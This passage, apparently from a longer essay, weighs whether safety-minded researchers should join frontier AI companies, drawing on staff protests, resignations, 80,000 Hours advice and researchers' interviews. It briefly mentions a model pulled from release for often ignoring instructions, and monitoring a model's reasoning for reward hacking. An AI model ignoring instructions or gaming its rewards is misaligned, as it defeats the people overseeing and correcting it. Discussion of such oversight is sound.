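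Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the evidence. The company might have found real breaches, and it might also have punished them more harshly because of who committed them. Either way, safety staff who work with outside auditors have to share sensitive information, and they will find it harder to judge what they can safely share if they don't know what these three did wrong. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Later in October, OpenAI extended monitoring of its own models after an outside review by METR.

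### Models that have not been released

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believe their company's strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release would involve feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

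OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. Anthropic gave up time by doing so, but it is unclear whether staff had to fight for the delay.

The companies have not released these models so far, but they have commercial reasons not to sell something they can't control. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, faults that would bother customers as well as safety staff. A harder test of staff influence would be a model that works well enough to earn a lot of money but that safety staff consider too dangerous to release.

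### Where pressure has worked

| Decision | Target | Pressure from staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Choice of chief executive | Public threat to quit | The board gave way |
| Superalignment's computing power | Leaders' priorities | Private, then a public resignation | The team reportedly went without, and OpenAI dissolved it |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Leaders' priorities | Unclear | Anthropic dropped it |
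| Brockman's second donation | Public policy | Private and public | He had no plans to give it |
| Illinois and California bills | Public policy | Private and public | OpenAI backed both |
| July letter | Public policy | Public | Companies signed a voluntary pledge on safeguards |
| Training pauses | Leaders' priorities | Public letter, alongside security incidents | Both companies took steps to pause |
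| Release of the strongest models | Leaders' priorities | Private, with anonymous interviews | Undecided |

Staff can most plausibly claim to have changed company decisions about public policy. Endorsing a bill or forgoing a donation is a much smaller sacrifice for an AI company than handing over a fifth of its chips or letting a competitor get ahead. Staff also did best when someone powerful was pushing in the same direction, such as investors in 2023 or hostile voters in 2026. Leike had no comparable ally, and he was asking for something expensive.

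Most of the successes involved public pressure, but that doesn't show that it works better than private persuasion. Journalists hear about open letters and resignations, but rarely about a product team that agrees to add a monitor after a few meetings, which is the kind of influence Nanda and Shah describe. None of these disputes was about a specific safeguard inside a model, so we can't learn from them how often private persuasion of that kind succeeds.

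## Is the hope of influence a good reason to take the job?

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours wrote that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. The organisation, which substantially updated its advice in August 2024, considers influence a bonus for people who expect to do good in some other way.

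It refers to fairly specific jobs, including research on making AI systems safe, work on company safety policies, and information security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model's weights. Someone in one of these jobs can reduce risk even if the company is making things worse overall. For example, a security engineer who keeps a dangerous model away from criminals has done something useful even if the chief executive never listens to her. An applicant can therefore ask whether the job would still be worth doing if she never changed anyone's mind.

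80,000 Hours expects that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference, and warns that they can backfire. For example, colleagues who hear a bad argument for caution may conclude that there are no good ones. 80,000 Hours advises staff to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer, and to save their objections for the most important issues. It also advises them to keep friends outside the company, have enough savings to quit, and watch for changes to their role, since some companies have suggested that applicants for risk-reduction jobs try out for different ones.

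80,000 Hours now speaks more urgently to people who already work at these companies. In a newer page, *What should you do next?*, it tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Only one of its three examples from OpenAI involves people who stayed, the employees who challenged the company's political activities. The other two are people who left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. The advice is about using influence people already have, so it gives less reason to join to a newcomer, who would need years to earn colleagues' trust and whose influence might soon disappear.

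### What former staff concluded

Miles Brundage had about as much access to OpenAI's leaders as an adviser can hope for. He worked there for more than six years, and when he left in 2024 his job was to advise its executives and board on their readiness for AGI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had already told them a fair amount about what the company needed to do. He wanted more freedom to publish, and expected governments to take his warnings more seriously once he left the industry.

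By his account, he had some success at OpenAI. His teams started its programme for having outsiders probe its models for weaknesses, and they drove its first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He still thought most people offered a job there should probably take it, but he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. Once an adviser has repeatedly told leaders about a gap like this, the value of staying depends on whether they close it.

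OpenAI divided Brundage's team among other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy research, left soon afterwards, telling colleagues she no longer saw a place for that kind of work at the company. Her work had depended on a senior ally and a team that OpenAI's leaders could break up.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, reached a much harsher conclusion. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic saying that the company's "culture is broken" and that its habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

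A Chinese-language account, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Staff were too rushed to consider major changes, and he concluded that the push for safety has to come from outside the company. Given his role in drafting the framework, this is a serious criticism of what written rules can achieve. He may have overstated it, since the framework itself came from work inside the company.

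Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a note reproduced by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't understood how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

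Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior people are more concerned. In his view, AI companies carry on because they need the revenue and don't trust their rivals to be as careful.

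This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a company safer by changing what people there believe. If Marks is right, Anthropic's senior staff already hold the beliefs a worried recruit would want to spread, and the company is still racing. Beth Barnes of METR saw something similar when she worked at OpenAI. She told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that many colleagues, if asked the right series of questions, would put the chance of their work killing all humans at 10% or 20%, but "it just wasn't really connecting".

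Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Even if an employee convinces an executive that the danger is real, the company will still face that pressure.

### How far to trust these accounts

Staff who stay have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on the company. They may also have to clear what they say. Before Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, he showed it to the company's communications staff. To his credit, he told readers this, and he said he was speaking only for himself. But few employees would publish a damaging account under those conditions.

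People who leave are a biased sample in the other direction. Suppose 100 people take safety jobs and half of them improve something. The successful half keep working and say little, because the details are confidential. Ten of the others resign and publish essays. A reader would find ten accounts of failure and none of success, even though the strategy worked half the time.

For years, OpenAI also kept many of the failures from becoming public. Before May 2024, departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped this after a public outcry. In his interview with Barnes, Wiblin said that hundreds of people had put up with the arrangement, and he and Barnes credited Kokotajlo and William Saunders with resisting it. The silence of people who left before the change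 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

It makes sense to give more weight to statements that run against the speaker's interests. Hubinger and Marks criticised their employer's whole industry while still working in it. Brundage recommended jobs at a company he was leaving. Shah admitted that Google's chief executive can overrule him. All four described limits on staff influence that a recruiter would have reason to leave out, though none said that staff have no influence.

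### Do researchers have the time and skills?

Barnes thinks the record of people who joined AI companies to shift their colleagues' views "looks pretty bad". She said many of them gave up and left. She often meets introverted technical people who plan to be a good influence but spend eight hours a day writing code, and she thinks it makes no sense for them to specialise in lobbying their colleagues.

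Barnes does see good reasons for some people to join. Someone who is gifted at institutional politics can spend most of their time on it. Others can get safety measures into the models a company ships, or run basic tests if the company won't let outsiders do so. Regulators also need a few insiders who would speak up if the company lied to them. Barnes warned that this takes unusual courage, and that someone who picks the best-paid and most comfortable job may be less likely to have it. She also believes companies screen out some applicants with very strong principles.

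Under Nanda's division of labour, a few senior colleagues handle the politics, which answers much of Barnes's objection. Barnes does favour having people inside AI companies to put safety measures into finished models, so she and Nanda disagree less about office politics than about where general safety research should happen.

Barnes would move most technical safety work outside the companies. She said that company security rules can slow experiments and that competitors will more readily adopt a method that didn't come from a rival. Shah, who considers company safety teams the biggest influence on technical safety, presumably gives more weight to working directly with the models and the people who build them. Outsiders can do a lot with openly available models, but they can't use them to learn which changes Gemini's engineers will accept. The case for joining is therefore stronger for someone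 who wants to adapt a known technique to a product than for someone who wants to invent a new one.

People on both sides have an interest in recruiting. Nanda and Shah hire for DeepMind, and Barnes runs an organisation she called "super starved for talent" in *The most important graph in AI right now*.

### Does the work make things worse?

Most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours considers this simple argument very powerful, and its rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect would be faster progress towards AI that could transform the world. Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025), in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, report a similar view from Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles.

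Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says that people disagree about which research does.

Holden Karnofsky offers the broadest defence of joining anyway. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He argued that the remaining developers, who don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, would take the investment and many of the recruits. He would like AI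 to move more slowly, but thinks this withdrawal would do more harm than good.

A year later, more than a thousand employees of competing companies asked for a way to slow down together, which makes Karnofsky's picture of the other developers look too simple. But employees don't control their companies, and his argument holds if even a few determined developers keep going.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the hope that staff have leverage, however. If a company could easily replace its worried researchers, losing them would barely slow it down, so their threats to leave would have little effect. 80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest companies are short of talent, so people in harmful jobs shouldn't assume that someone equally good would have done the same work.

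People who take the job mainly for influence face a conflict, because the employees with the most influence tend to be those who build the best models, and that work does the most to speed up the race. Brundage encouraged even people working on new capabilities to use their influence for safety, but 80,000 Hours would steer people away from those jobs unless they strongly trust the company's leaders. Its advice seems safer, because people in those jobs speed up the race from their first day and may never gain influence.

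Another worry is that respected safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is. Robinson's reports accompanied launches by a company whose culture he came to consider broken. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues more broadly that effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours grew, has become too close to AI companies. But staff can also use their credibility against their employers, as Hubinger and Marks did when they made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss.

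Karnofsky argues that a responsible company can also influence its competitors. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for them to copy, test policies that governments might later require, and attract recruits who would otherwise go elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. That would be a large effect for one company's policy, though the frameworks have proved easy to revise.

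Karnofsky's model for this is campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners persuaded grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he estimates that companies have kept about half of those promises or more. He attributes the success to demands that were cheap to meet and bad publicity for companies that refused. This is a good argument for asking companies for affordable improvements, but protesters and charities made the demands, not employees. His example therefore gives some support to Barnes's view that people have influenced companies more effectively from outside.

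### Pay, colleagues and changing views

Even someone who joins for good reasons may hold to them less firmly over time. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", high pay that often rewards people for staying longer and makes them slow to leave when they think they should. Colleagues may also sway a recruit who thinks the company underestimates the danger, since the recruit will spend every day with people the company selected partly for their belief in what it is doing.

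80,000 Hours adds that colleagues may also change a recruit's mind with good arguments. Both kinds of change feel the same to the recruit. Friends with no financial stake in the company can help the recruit tell them apart, and so can a list, written before the first day, of events that would be a reason to leave.

Hubinger and Marks show that people can work at an AI company for a long time and stay frightened of what it is building. But a person may keep her beliefs and become less willing to act on them. Someone who puts a 10% chance on human extinction can always find a reason to stay another year, particularly if she believes that her replacement would care less. Sometimes that reason is correct, so staying doesn't prove that money has corrupted her.

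Working at an AI company can also limit later career options, because governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares in it. For people who expect to do most of their good later, outside AI companies, this weighs against the advantage of learning how frontier systems work.

### Who should go, and to which company?

Nanda described to 80,000 Hours the kind of person who could do well at a company with little interest in safety. This person has experience of getting things done in organisations, notices and creates opportunities, and can work happily with people she disagrees with on important questions. She also thinks independently. Nanda finds this hard himself, and he advised people who are no better at it than he is to avoid such companies.

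Few people have all four traits, and a good research record is little evidence of any except perhaps initiative. Nanda set this standard for the harder workplaces. At a company with an established safety team, a newcomer can leave much of the diplomacy to senior colleagues and rely on the rest of the team for independent opinions.

A careless company has more safety problems left to fix, so its first safety researcher will probably add more than one more researcher at Anthropic would. That first researcher may be the only person at the company who reads the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies that have few safety staff. Nanda wants an excellent safety team at every frontier company, whatever its leaders believe. He suggests starting with work the company already has a commercial reason to want, such as monitoring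 a model's reasoning for reward hacking.

How much is left to fix matters only if the company will let someone fix it. Nanda expects certain people to have a big impact at such companies, and many others to have little. Shah was pessimistic about what even ten safety researchers could achieve at the careless company Shlegeris imagined. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to join a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them.

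Barnes wants at least a few people who really care at every frontier company, to put basic safeguards in place, run basic tests and watch for serious misconduct, but she doesn't want everyone to take such jobs. That seems a reasonable compromise. For the few people who can do this work well, one of the first such jobs at a careless company is probably worth more than another place on a large team. Most other applicants will do better on a team that has a specific task for them, inside a careful company or outside the industry.

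80,000 Hours recommends judging how careful a company is by how it spends its money, because statements are easy to make and employees tend to believe in their company's decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team would have looked like a strong sign of care. An applicant should ask whether the team she would join has received what it was promised, and try to check the answer with someone who has left.
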